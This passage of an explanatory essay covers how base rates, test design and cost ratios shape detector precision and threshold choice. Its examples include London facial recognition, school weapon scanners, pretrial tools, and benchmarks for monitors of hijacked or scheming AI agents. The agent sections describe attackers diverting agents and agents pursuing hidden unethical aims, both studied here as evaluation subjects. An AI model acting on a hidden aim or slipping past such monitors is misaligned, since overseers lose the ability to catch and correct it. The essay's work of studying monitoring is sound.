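Nobody knows how many listed people walked past without an alert, so the hit rate is uncertain. If it was 80%, about 2,600 of the three million faces belonged to listed people, a base rate of roughly 1 in 1,160. The false-alarm rate was about 1 in 300,000, which makes the likelihood ratio about 240,000. At that base rate, 50% precision requires a likelihood ratio of only about 1,160.

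Precision stayed high in 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from January to 16 October. Its rows add up to about 4.6 million faces, 2,880 alerts, 1,500 arrests and 17 confirmed false alerts. The force also recorded about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, and left about a dozen unclassified. Even if all of these were also false, precision would be about 97%.

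Earlier results were far worse. At the Cardiff final in 2017, South Wales Police's software wrongly flagged about one fan in 74, and 93% of its flags were wrong. The Met's false-alarm rate in 2024–25 was about 4,000 times lower. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, had earlier calculated that about 85% of the Met's matches up to that point were false. It also reported seeing officers let people walk on after alerts that the force then recorded as correct, which is a reason to look at how the force confirms its matches.

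#### The watchlist affects precision too

The software compares every face with every picture on the list, so a longer list creates more chances for a false match. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* cites a 2023 laboratory test of the Met's software in which about one person in 6,000 falsely matched an image on a list of 10,000. At that rate, three million faces would have produced 500 false alerts instead of ten, and precision would have been about 80%. The Met's stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference. The force typically uses a similarity score of 0.64, while the laboratory figure is for 0.6, which Jacques gives as the Met's minimum.

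The 2026 lists mostly held between 17,000 and 19,000 entries, so 17 false alerts from 4.6 million faces is roughly one error per 5 billion comparisons. Doubling the list would about double the false alerts. The effect on precision would depend on who was added. People likely to pass the camera would add true alerts as well, while people who live elsewhere would add almost nothing but errors. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, doubts that the force tailors its lists to each location. At one deployment in July 2024, there were nearly 50 listed people for every face the cameras scanned.

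A trial at London railway stations shows that a tiny false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee high precision. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false-alarm rate was about the same as the Met's, but precision was zero. At the Met's success rate, scanning that many faces would have produced about 230 correct alerts. Either very few people on the watchlist used those stations or the system missed them, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) puts the eventual total at more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and with no arrests directly from the system.

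#### A correct match may not be a danger

The Met's 99.5% is the share of alerts that correctly identified someone on the list. If an alert counts as correct only when it leads to an arrest, precision in the same year was 46% (962 of 2,077 alerts). More than a quarter of those arrests, or about 12% of all alerts, involved violence against women and girls.

Many alerts that led to no arrest correctly identified people who posed no danger on the street. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Garbett reports that across 2025 officers made 1,130 arrests and stopped 925 people without taking further action. Garbett also reports that theft and related offences were the most common ground for arrest in the Met's annual report. The force could defend many of those stops as checks on people under court orders, but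 the 99.5% is not evidence that nearly everyone it stopped was dangerous.

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the scanned faces belonged to Black people. If half did, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a third did, this would happen about 0.3% of the time.

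### Why people misread a flag

The Met reports a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. A reader could easily mistake this for the share of alerts that were wrong, which was about 0.5%. Confusing the two does little harm in London, where both figures are small. In Cardiff, however, false alerts were 1.4% of faces scanned and 93% of all alerts.

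Psychologists call a closely related mistake *base-rate neglect*, which means judging a case by its specific evidence while ignoring how rare the thing in question is. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a set of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group read that the set held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group read the reverse. On average, the first group put the probability that each person was an engineer at 50%, and the second group put it at 55%. By Bayes' rule the odds should have differed by a factor of 5.4, so if 50% was right for the first group, the second should have said about 84%. Participants used the base rates correctly when they had no sketch, but they answered about 50% when given a sketch written to reveal nothing about the man's profession.

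Doctors make similar errors. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, if it affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The question didn't include the hit rate, but if the test catches every case, the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 said so, and the most common answer was 95%. Some respondents may have taken "false positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are wrong, which would make 95% correct. Buyers of detection software could misread a vendor's figures in the same way.

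#### Counts are easier than percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that much of the difficulty comes from how problems present the numbers. *Natural frequencies* are counts that start from one whole group and divide it step by step, as the table at the start of this section does. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), they gave 60 students 15 problems, some stated in probabilities and some in natural frequencies. In one problem, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 without it. To find the share of women with positive tests who have cancer, the solver only has to divide 8 by 103, which gives about 8%. With the standard set of figures, the students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problem used probabilities and 46% when it used frequencies.

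Later work confirmed the benefit but suggested it was smaller. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined 35 studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* and estimated that about 4% of people solve such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Since most people still get the wrong answer with natural frequencies, it is safer for a system to display the precision than to expect a guard or a judge to calculate it. Pollanen proposes a label of this kind for pretrial reports. At a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, the judge would see on the label that the flag is correct about one time in nine.

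#### Koehler's critique

Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated these findings. People rarely ignore base rates altogether. Even in the engineer experiment the two groups differed by five points, and people give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience or see a causal link to the case. Koehler also denied that a published base rate is automatically the right starting point. Outside the laboratory, base rates may be unreliable, out of date, or drawn from a different group, so a person may have good reasons to give them little weight.

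This is a fair criticism of experiments that supply one base rate and treat one answer as correct. A judge may know that a defendant differs from the average in ways the tool doesn't record, and can reasonably start from different odds. But in the city of a million people, with the same detector, threats would have to be 100 times as common as estimated for half the flags to be correct.

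## Measure a detector's errors when real threats are scarce

Calculating precision requires measuring a detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Testers usually use test sets with a much higher proportion of threats than the real world has, because a set with realistic proportions might need a million cases to include a hundred threats. This is a sensible way to measure a hit rate, but it makes several popular scores misleading.

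### High scores, mostly false flags

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested software that looks for signs of hijacking in the log of an AI agent's finished session. An agent is hijacked when an attacker diverts it to the attacker's own ends. The main test set contained 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. One detector, a simple statistical model, caught 77.1% of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the harmless ones. Those two rates determine how it would score at any other base rate.

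| Base rate | AUC | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.879 | 79% | 0.79 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.879 | 81% | 0.14 | 7.6% | 12.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.879 | 81% | 0.008 | 0.4% | 249 |

Accuracy rises slightly as the flags become almost useless. When nearly every case is harmless, accuracy is close to the share of harmless cases that the detector doesn't flag, which is 81% here. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model can be 99% accurate and detect nothing. The AUC is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

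F1 combines precision and the hit rate into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate ÷ (precision + hit rate)

A detector's F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, falls when threats are rare, but the reported score reflects this only if someone recalculates it for the real base rate. On a test set that is half threats, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a hit rate of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps that its plan will end in an unethical act. Its 1,000 action sequences come in pairs, one honest and one with a hidden aim. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, almost certainly by flagging everything. It scored higher than two much larger models, GPT-4o (0.613) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.455).

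F1 also leaves out correct rejections, so it can hide a large burden on innocent people. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated 51 days at a company and asked ten AI models to find the employees who were stealing data or abusing their access. Each model first picked out people to investigate, then gave a verdict on each of them. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had a final F1 of 0.80, with two correct verdicts and one wrong one. But in records from before any wrongdoing began, DeepSeek wrongly flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees (2.1%) and Llama flagged 39 of 48 (81.3%). In the main test, DeepSeek investigated three people and Llama investigated 41. Their F1 scores at that first stage were 0.80 and 0.093, and the final scores were equal because the second stage cleared almost everyone Llama had picked out.

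### Reweight the results to the real base rate

The remedy is to measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, at the threshold that will be used, and put them into Bayes' rule with the base rate expected in practice. This can change which detector looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. The combination looked better before the results were reweighted for a 1% base rate of AI-generated images. At that rate, its precision is 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector, because its false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high.

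Few evaluations measure a detector's errors when real threats are scarce. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and that no evaluation varied that share. Pollanen found a similar gap in pretrial risk assessment, where the major validation studies typically report the AUC but rarely the precision at the threshold that courts use.

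Reweighting still needs a believable base rate. PreAct-Bench reports precision at a base rate of 8%, and illustrates how the base rate affects precision with a monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. At 8%, 44% of that monitor's flags are right. The 8% comes from studies of how often people send malicious requests to chatbots. A user asking for something harmful is different from an agent pursuing a hidden aim, and PreAct-Bench acknowledges in a footnote that the figure is only the closest available proxy.

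OpenAI's experience with its own coding agents suggests that 8% is much too high for that setting. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real session reached the highest level. That is at most one alert per 10,000 sessions. This figure leaves out whatever the monitor missed, so it isn't a base rate, and OpenAI was not looking for quite the same behaviour. If one session in 10,000 were bad, only about one flag in 1,100 from PreAct-Bench's example monitor would be right. At a base rate of 1%, it would be one in 12.

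The true rate of hijacked agents is also unknown. Abbasi and colleagues assume a rate of 2% for their headline result and report results for rates from 1% to 10%, but some buyers may face rates below 1%.

### Choose harmless cases that resemble everyday ones

A false-alarm rate is an average over the harmless cases in the test, and some kinds are much easier to mistake for threats than others. The statistical model in Abbasi and colleagues' study wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that the benchmark includes as difficult cases. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions, so the overall false-alarm rate was 19.2%.

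At a base rate of 2%, the model's precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary, 7.6% with the test's mix, and 3.9% if all of them are hard. Going from all ordinary to all hard lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to 0.6%. A tester could therefore triple the reported precision, without changing the detector or the base rate, by using only ordinary harmless sessions instead of only hard ones.

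The mix of test cases can also make a detector look worse than it is. PreAct-Bench pairs each unethical sequence with an honest one for the same task, so that a monitor can't succeed by recognising the topic. Real agents mostly do routine work that doesn't resemble a concealed plot, and a monitor might wrongly flag less of it. The benchmark's precision figures may be too high because of the 8% base rate and too low because of the paired cases. Nobody can tell which error is larger without testing the monitors on ordinary work.

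In Flynt's simulation, all eight models with a final F1 of 0.80 wrongly accused the same employee, whose account one of the attackers had used. Victims and bystanders are likely to be hard to classify correctly in real investigations too, because their records contain traces of the attack. A test set needs enough of them for an analyst to report their false-alarm rate separately. To calculate the overall false-alarm rate, the analyst should then weight each kind of harmless case by how often it occurs where the system will run.

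### How many cases a test needs

By the rule of three, a test with no false alarms in 3,000 harmless cases is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.1%. If one person in 10,000 is a threat and the hit rate is 90%, precision could be as low as 8%. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

| Harmless cases tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Lowest plausible precision |
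|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 47% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 90% |

One of the agent detectors, which read the full text of each session, flagged none of the 825 harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of at most 0.4% and, at a 2% attack rate, a precision of at least 77%. If the attack rate were 0.1%, the detector's precision could be as low as about 15%. GPT-5.4 achieved a precision of 1.000 in PreAct-Bench, but even if it had judged 1,000 honest sequences without an error, its precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 could be as low as about 2%.

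Real threats are harder to collect than harmless cases, so a detector's hit rate is usually less certain than its false-alarm rate. If a detector catches 18 of 20 known threats, its measured hit rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 70% to 97%, so it may miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of threats. Even if it caught all 20, the lower limit would be only 84%. If it caught 180 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%.

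As in the city of a million people, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the hit rate, so a tester who wants to know how often flags will be correct should spend the budget on more harmless cases. The hit rate matters more for the harm the system fails to prevent, and estimating how many attacks will get through requires more threat cases.

Flynt's simulation tested the models on only two guilty employees. All ten models found both, but a model that catches half of such people would find both one time in four. The two best models, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, ranked above the other eight because of a verdict on a single person. DeepSeek made one mistake among 48 people, which gives an error rate of 2.1% with an interval from 0.4% to 11%. The gap between 2.1% and 81.3% is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between models in a test of this size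 mean very little.

These intervals also assume that the cases are independent. Three thousand video frames of the same 30 people are closer to 30 cases than to 3,000, because a coat that looks like a gun in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Abbasi and colleagues had this problem with AgentDojo, their second set of agent sessions. Its 2,294 hijacked sessions involved only 30 attack goals, and a single AI model had produced 81% of the sessions. The researchers therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole groups of related sessions. A school or a police force can make a similar correction by counting people or days instead of frames.

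### Test on data the developer did not use

A detector can score almost perfectly by learning quirks of the test set. The full-text detector had an AUC of 0.999 on the fully synthetic benchmark that supplied its training data, but 0.520 on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing. The first benchmark's text differed between categories in ways unrelated to hijacking. For instance, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of its ordinary training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones.

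Every detector trained on the first benchmark scored near chance on the second, AgentDojo, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. To test whether AgentDojo was simply too hard, the authors retrained the same designs on it and got AUCs from 0.74 to 0.996. So AgentDojo did contain a usable signal, but the detectors trained on the first benchmark had learned the wrong one. The two benchmarks differ in so many ways that the study can't show which difference caused the failure.

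AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. It was not trained on either set and did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUC of 0.93. But with an open Llama model making the judgements, only 9.6% of its flags would be right at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32% would be right on AgentDojo but only 5.4% on the first benchmark, where it wrongly flagged 31% of harmless sessions, compared with 4% on AgentDojo. The 32% is based on only about 15 false alarms, so its interval is wide, from 20% to 59%.

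Thresholds also transfer poorly to new data. Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, then kept it fixed for the test. One detector caught only 68% of the test attacks. The statistical model wrongly flagged between 50% and 72% of harmless sessions when their subject area, such as email or banking, was absent from its training data, up from between 12% and 32%. Adjusting the thresholds after seeing the test results would have hidden these failures without preventing them in real use. The researchers advise security teams to check a threshold on their own agents' sessions before trusting its alerts.

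The pass mark also needs to be set in advance and kept. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a paper about detectors applied to price data, gives an example. The researchers had registered in advance that they would claim a fast market effect if a certain measure reached 0.30. It came out at 0.068, so they made no claim, though they admit they were tempted to relax the standard.

### When only flagged people have known outcomes

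Once a detector is in use, organisations mostly learn the truth only about the people it flags. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. A guard who searches everyone the scanner flags can measure its precision, because each search shows whether the flag was right. Measuring the hit rate also requires knowing about the threats the scanner missed.

Nashville has had both a detection and a miss. Education Week (2026) reports that police there arrested a 17-year-old in March after an AI detector identified a loaded handgun in a backpack. GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025) describes how software at the city's Antioch High School failed to detect a student's gun in January 2025, and the student then shot people in the cafeteria. That miss came to light only because the student fired the gun, so nobody can count any guns that students carried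 in undetected and took home again.

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 visitors carry guns and a scanner flags 12 of them. Only one of the eight it misses is later discovered. The recorded hit rate is then 12 out of 13, or 92%, when the true rate is 60%. Searching a random sample of the visitors who were not flagged would remove the bias, but a search of 1,000 of them would find only 0.8 guns on average. For rare dangers, testers have to stage threats, for example by sending staff through with disabled weapons, and accept that a real attacker may behave differently.

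OpenAI's check on its monitor has the same weakness. The company says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is reassuring about the kind of misbehaviour that employees notice, but an incident that both employees and the monitor missed would not appear in either count.

Arrest records add a further distortion, since a tool that predicts arrests well may partly be predicting who is watched. Pollanen argues that uneven surveillance also lowers the highest precision any tool can reach from such records. Adding more arrest records would narrow the statistical interval around the wrong quantity. Datasets built from an older detector's flags have a related problem, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* calls "silent contamination". If developers treat every flag as a real threat, they pass the old detector's false alarms on to the new one as examples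 of threats. The rarer real threats are, the larger the share of false alarms among those examples.

#### Labels from an imperfect judge

Even when every case gets a label, the label may be wrong. Human annotators in PreAct-Bench agreed only moderately, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Developers increasingly ask a language model to label test cases instead, because it can handle thousands of them. If the judge has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, then

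share the judge labels bad = f + (h − f) × true share

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to test whether a model's true failure rate is below a limit. People first label a small sample to estimate h and f, and the judge then labels a large one. The method sets a stricter pass mark to allow for chance in the large sample and uncertainty in both estimates, so an unsafe model rarely passes. If the judge is poor enough, using the human-labelled sample alone works better.

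This method is imprecise when bad cases are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly labels 5 of 100 harmless ones as bad, and in the large sample it labels 6% of cases as bad. The equation gives a true rate of 1.2%. But with only 100 harmless cases tested, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the true rate could be anything from zero to about 4%. People would have to label more harmless cases to narrow that range, because having the same judge label another million cases would not make its false-alarm rate any more certain.

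### A field trial at a Pennsylvania school

Laboratory tests can't establish how often a sensor will react to the things people carry every day. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania learned this with Wi-AI, which looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, reported that the developer, a Carnegie Mellon University spinout called CurvePoint, had installed the system at five of the school's doorways as part of a pilot planned for 15 districts. According to CurvePoint's chief executive, the system had identified concealed weapons in laboratory tests with 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate. CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security* quotes the chief executive calling these "great numbers". Reese also reported the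 executive's warning that a real school might contain weapons or hiding methods new to the system.

Those numbers would have been poor for a school entrance. If 1,000 students arrive each morning, a 4% false-alarm rate means 40 false alarms a day. If one student in 10,000 brings a gun on a given day, the school would see one armed student and about 400 false alarms every two weeks. Even if we generously treat the 95% as a hit rate, only about one flag in 420 would be right.

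The trial went worse than the laboratory tests. The school had switched the system off by November 2026, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI the school's main security system. "It's not near 95%," the superintendent told a local television station. CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency".

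The district's target of 95% accuracy was a poor one. Almost every student is unarmed, so a system that met it would wrongly flag about 50 of 1,000 students a day, while a switched-off sensor would be more than 99.9% accurate. A maximum number of false alarms per morning and a minimum hit rate in staged tests would have been more useful targets. The district could have worked out both before installation from the number of students and the number of searches its staff could manage.

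The trial did succeed in finding false alarms, though. A school supplies a thousand harmless cases every morning, with the real mix of bags, bottles and electronics, so a few weeks of counting would give a precise false-alarm rate. The district had kept its walk-through weapons detectors, so it still had other protection when it found the problem, and it will get its money back. Those detectors could also serve as a check in a future trial. If students passed through both systems, a gun that only the walk-through detector found would be recorded as a miss for the Wi-Fi sensor. A gun that both missed would still go uncounted, and guns are so rare that ordinary school days alone might take years to supply even 20 known threats, which would still leave the hit rate very uncertain.

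## Weigh the errors and set the threshold

The right setting for the Hempfield sensor depends on both its errors and how much worse it is to miss a gun than to search a student carrying a water bottle. Even perfect measurements of the errors would therefore not have been enough for the school to choose the setting.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Call the cost of a missed threat C_miss and the cost of a false alarm C_FA, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If a case has probability p of being a threat, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

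p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio C_miss ÷ C_FA. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, a patient should have the procedure when the risk of cancer exceeds 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. A ratio of 1,000 puts the threshold at 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on computer-security alerts, uses this rule instead of the usual 50% threshold, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

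An equivalent rule uses the strength of the evidence. At a given score, divide the height of the threat hump by the height of the harmless hump, and flag the case if this evidence ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − π) ÷ π] × [C_FA ÷ C_miss]

where π is the base rate. If both humps are bell curves with the same spread, the threshold lies

d′ ÷ 2 + ln β ÷ d′

standard deviations above the middle of the harmless hump (ln is the natural logarithm).

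An unusually good detector, with a d′ of 3, might screen the city of a million people with 100 real threats. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 9,999 ÷ 1,000, or about 10, and the threshold is 1.5 + 0.77 = 2.27. The detector catches 77 of the 100 threats and flags about 11,700 innocent people. After an attack, officials might decide that a miss is 10,000 times as bad. Then β falls to 1 and the threshold to 1.5, and the detector catches 16 or 17 more threats but flags about 55,000 more innocent people.

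For rare threats, β depends almost entirely on the base rate multiplied by the cost ratio. An official who thinks attacks have become ten times as common will therefore choose the same threshold as one who now thinks each attack is ten times as bad, but counting attacks can prove only the first official wrong.

Even with the best threshold, a weak detector helps little. With a d′ of 1 and a cost ratio of 1,000, the detector catches fewer than 4 of the 100 threats at that threshold and flags about 2,500 innocent people. The total cost of errors is only 1% lower than with no detector.

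### When correct decisions have costs too

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, calculate the expected value of a threshold from all four outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If V is the value of an outcome, the best threshold is where the evidence ratio equals

β = [(1 − π) ÷ π] × [(V_correct rejection − V_false alarm) ÷ (V_hit − V_miss)]

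The difference V_hit − V_miss is the benefit of flagging a real threat, which may be much less than the harm of an attack. If guards who receive a correct alert stop only one attack in ten, a cost ratio of 10,000 falls to 1,000.

*Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) repeats a legal scholar's example from criminal trials, in which a wrongful conviction has a value of −10, a wrongful acquittal −1, a correct conviction 1 and a correct acquittal 0. If only the two errors count, the standard of proof would be 10/11, or 91%. If all four outcomes count, it would be 10/12, or 83%.

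Preventive detention deprives people of liberty even when the decision to detain them is correct. Suppose detention does harm D to anyone detained and prevents a crime of harm K if the person is dangerous. If p is the probability that the person is dangerous, detention averts more harm than it inflicts only when p × K > D. The threshold is therefore D ÷ K, not the D ÷ (D + K) that comes from counting only the harm of errors. If a spell in jail is as bad as the crime, the court would need to be certain that the person is dangerous, whereas the errors-only formula would let it detain at 50%.

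The harm from a missed threat also varies, since one attacker may hurt nobody and another may kill fifty people. The threshold should be based on the average cost ratio. Lynn and colleagues show that averaging the thresholds for mild and severe outcomes gives a different answer. If half the threats in the city have a cost ratio of 100, half have a ratio of 10,000, and the detector can't distinguish them, the average ratio is 5,050 and the best threshold is 1.73. Averaging the separate thresholds would give 2.27, which is too high.

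### Average and marginal precision

At a cost ratio of 1,000, about one in 153 flags overall is correct, but only one in 1,001 people who score exactly at the threshold is a threat. *Marginal precision*, the share of correct flags among those that a small change in the threshold would add or remove, is the relevant figure for deciding whether to move it.

Lowering the threshold from 2.27 to 1.5 reduces average precision to about one in 717, but only about one in 3,340 of the extra people flagged is a threat. An official who defends the change by quoting the new average makes the extra flags look nearly five times as accurate as they are. The number needed to detain is also an average, so it understates how many of the least risky detainees a court holds for each offence it prevents.

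### Other rules for choosing a threshold

Organisations often choose a threshold without stating a cost ratio, but their choice still implies one. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the same detector in the same city.

| Rule | Threshold | Threats caught, of 100 | Innocent people flagged | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag when a threat is more likely than not | 4.57 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
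| Flag the 500 highest scores | 3.31 | 38 | 460 | 43 |
| Cap the false-alarm rate at 0.1% | 3.09 | 46 | 1,000 | 85 |
| Cost ratio of 1,000 | 2.27 | 77 | 11,700 | 1,000 |
| Cost ratio of 10,000 | 1.50 | 93 | 66,800 | 10,000 |

The Neyman–Pearson rule caps the false-alarm rate and catches as many threats as the cap allows. It needs no estimate of the base rate, and it gives innocent people a limit that an outsider can check. But it ignores how common the danger is. If threats became a hundred times rarer, the same cap would produce about 1,000 false alarms to catch one threat every two years or so, assuming one screening a year.

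The cap on false alarms should hold for the people screened, not only for the test set. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025) warns that if a method meets the cap only on average, the true false-alarm rate may have around a 50% chance of exceeding it. One safe procedure is to set the threshold just above the highest score among 3,000 harmless cases. By the rule of three, this meets a 0.1% cap with 95% confidence, but it misses more threats.

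A fixed review capacity is often the most realistic limit. If analysts can read 500 alerts a month, a threshold that produces 11,700 will leave most of them unread. Flagging the 500 highest scores uses the staff fully, but it gives them 500 people to investigate even in a month with no threats. In the example, the next person below the cut-off has about a 1 in 44 chance of being a threat. Leaving that person unflagged makes sense only if missing a threat is at most about 43 times as bad as a false alarm, so an agency that believes the ratio is 1,000 should hire more analysts.

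#### Net benefit

Doctors use decision-curve analysis to judge whether a prediction model is worth using at all. According to *Decision curve analysis*, researchers introduced it in 2006. It starts from the threshold probability, p_t, which is the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to act, and calculates

net benefit = (hits ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × p_t ÷ (1 − p_t)

where n is the number of people screened. At a cost ratio of 1,000, each false alarm cancels a thousandth of a hit. The strong detector's 77 hits and 11,700 false alarms are therefore worth as much as 65 hits without any false alarms. The weak detector is worth one hit. Flagging nobody is worth zero, and flagging everyone is worth −900. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* counts a classifier as useful only when it beats both of those default policies.

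Analysts plot net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, so people who disagree about the cost ratio can each look up the result for their own. The range needs to suit the danger. *Integrating Clinical Priorities*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, uses 5% to 50%. For the city, even a 5% threshold implies a cost ratio of only 19, so a chart with that range would leave out the lower thresholds that officials are most likely to argue about.

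#### Leaving doubtful cases to a reviewer

A single threshold forces a yes or a no in every case. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) adds manual review as a third option with its own loss. If a review has a loss of 1, a false alarm 5 and a miss 20, expected loss is lowest when the system automatically clears cases below a 5% probability of danger, automatically acts on those above 80%, and sends the rest to a person. Without review, the threshold would be 20%. The calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they do, the range sent to review should be narrower.

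To reduce misses, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment* also escalates uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the cost-based threshold. This makes sense if the extra step is a brief review by an analyst. If escalation leads to the same action as any other flag, it counts the harm of a miss twice, because the threshold already includes that harm.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

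A cost-based threshold compares a stated probability with a fixed number. If only 1% of the people a model scores at 10% are dangerous, the system will flag people whose risk is far below the threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes this criticism of fixed cost thresholds and argues that a system should be able to abstain when it is unsure. Recalibration corrects the probabilities so that the threshold applies at the intended level of risk, but it can't make the detector better at separating threats from harmless cases.

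*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that if the threshold is fixed, scores need to be calibrated only at the threshold, since all others need only fall on the correct side of it. Calibration over a wider range lets the operator move the threshold when the base rate or the cost ratio changes.

A common summary of calibration can hide an error near the threshold. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), a study of models that screen chatbot exchanges for unsafe content, uses the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, analysts sort cases into bins by the model's confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 99% of cases but gives the other 1% a threat probability of 10% when the true figure is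 1%. Its expected calibration error is only 0.0009. Yet with a cost ratio of 50, which puts the threshold at about 2%, it would flag that entire 1% of cases, or 10,000 people in the city, when it should flag none of them.

Good calibration also leaves differences between individuals hidden. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains that calibration ensures only that a score matches the average risk of the people who share it. In a group with a stated risk of 2%, nine in ten people might have no risk and one in ten a risk of 20%. With a threshold of 5%, the system flags none of them, including those with a risk of 20%.

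#### Correcting for a different base rate

A model trained on a set that is half threats learns to expect threats half the time. If its scores are calibrated for that set, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

corrected odds = stated odds × [π_use ÷ (1 − π_use)] ÷ [π_train ÷ (1 − π_train)]

Here π_train is the base rate in the training data and π_use is the base rate where the system will run. An uncorrected score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. In a city where one person in 10,000 is a threat, the corrected odds are 9 ÷ 9,999, which is a probability of 0.09%. That is just below the 0.1% threshold that applies when missing a threat is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so the system should not flag someone with this score. The uncorrected score would have to be about 91%.

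The correction assumes that threats and harmless cases each score as they did in training, and that only their proportions have changed. If a larger share of harmless people look suspicious than in training, or attackers have learned to hide, the formula will give a precise but wrong answer.

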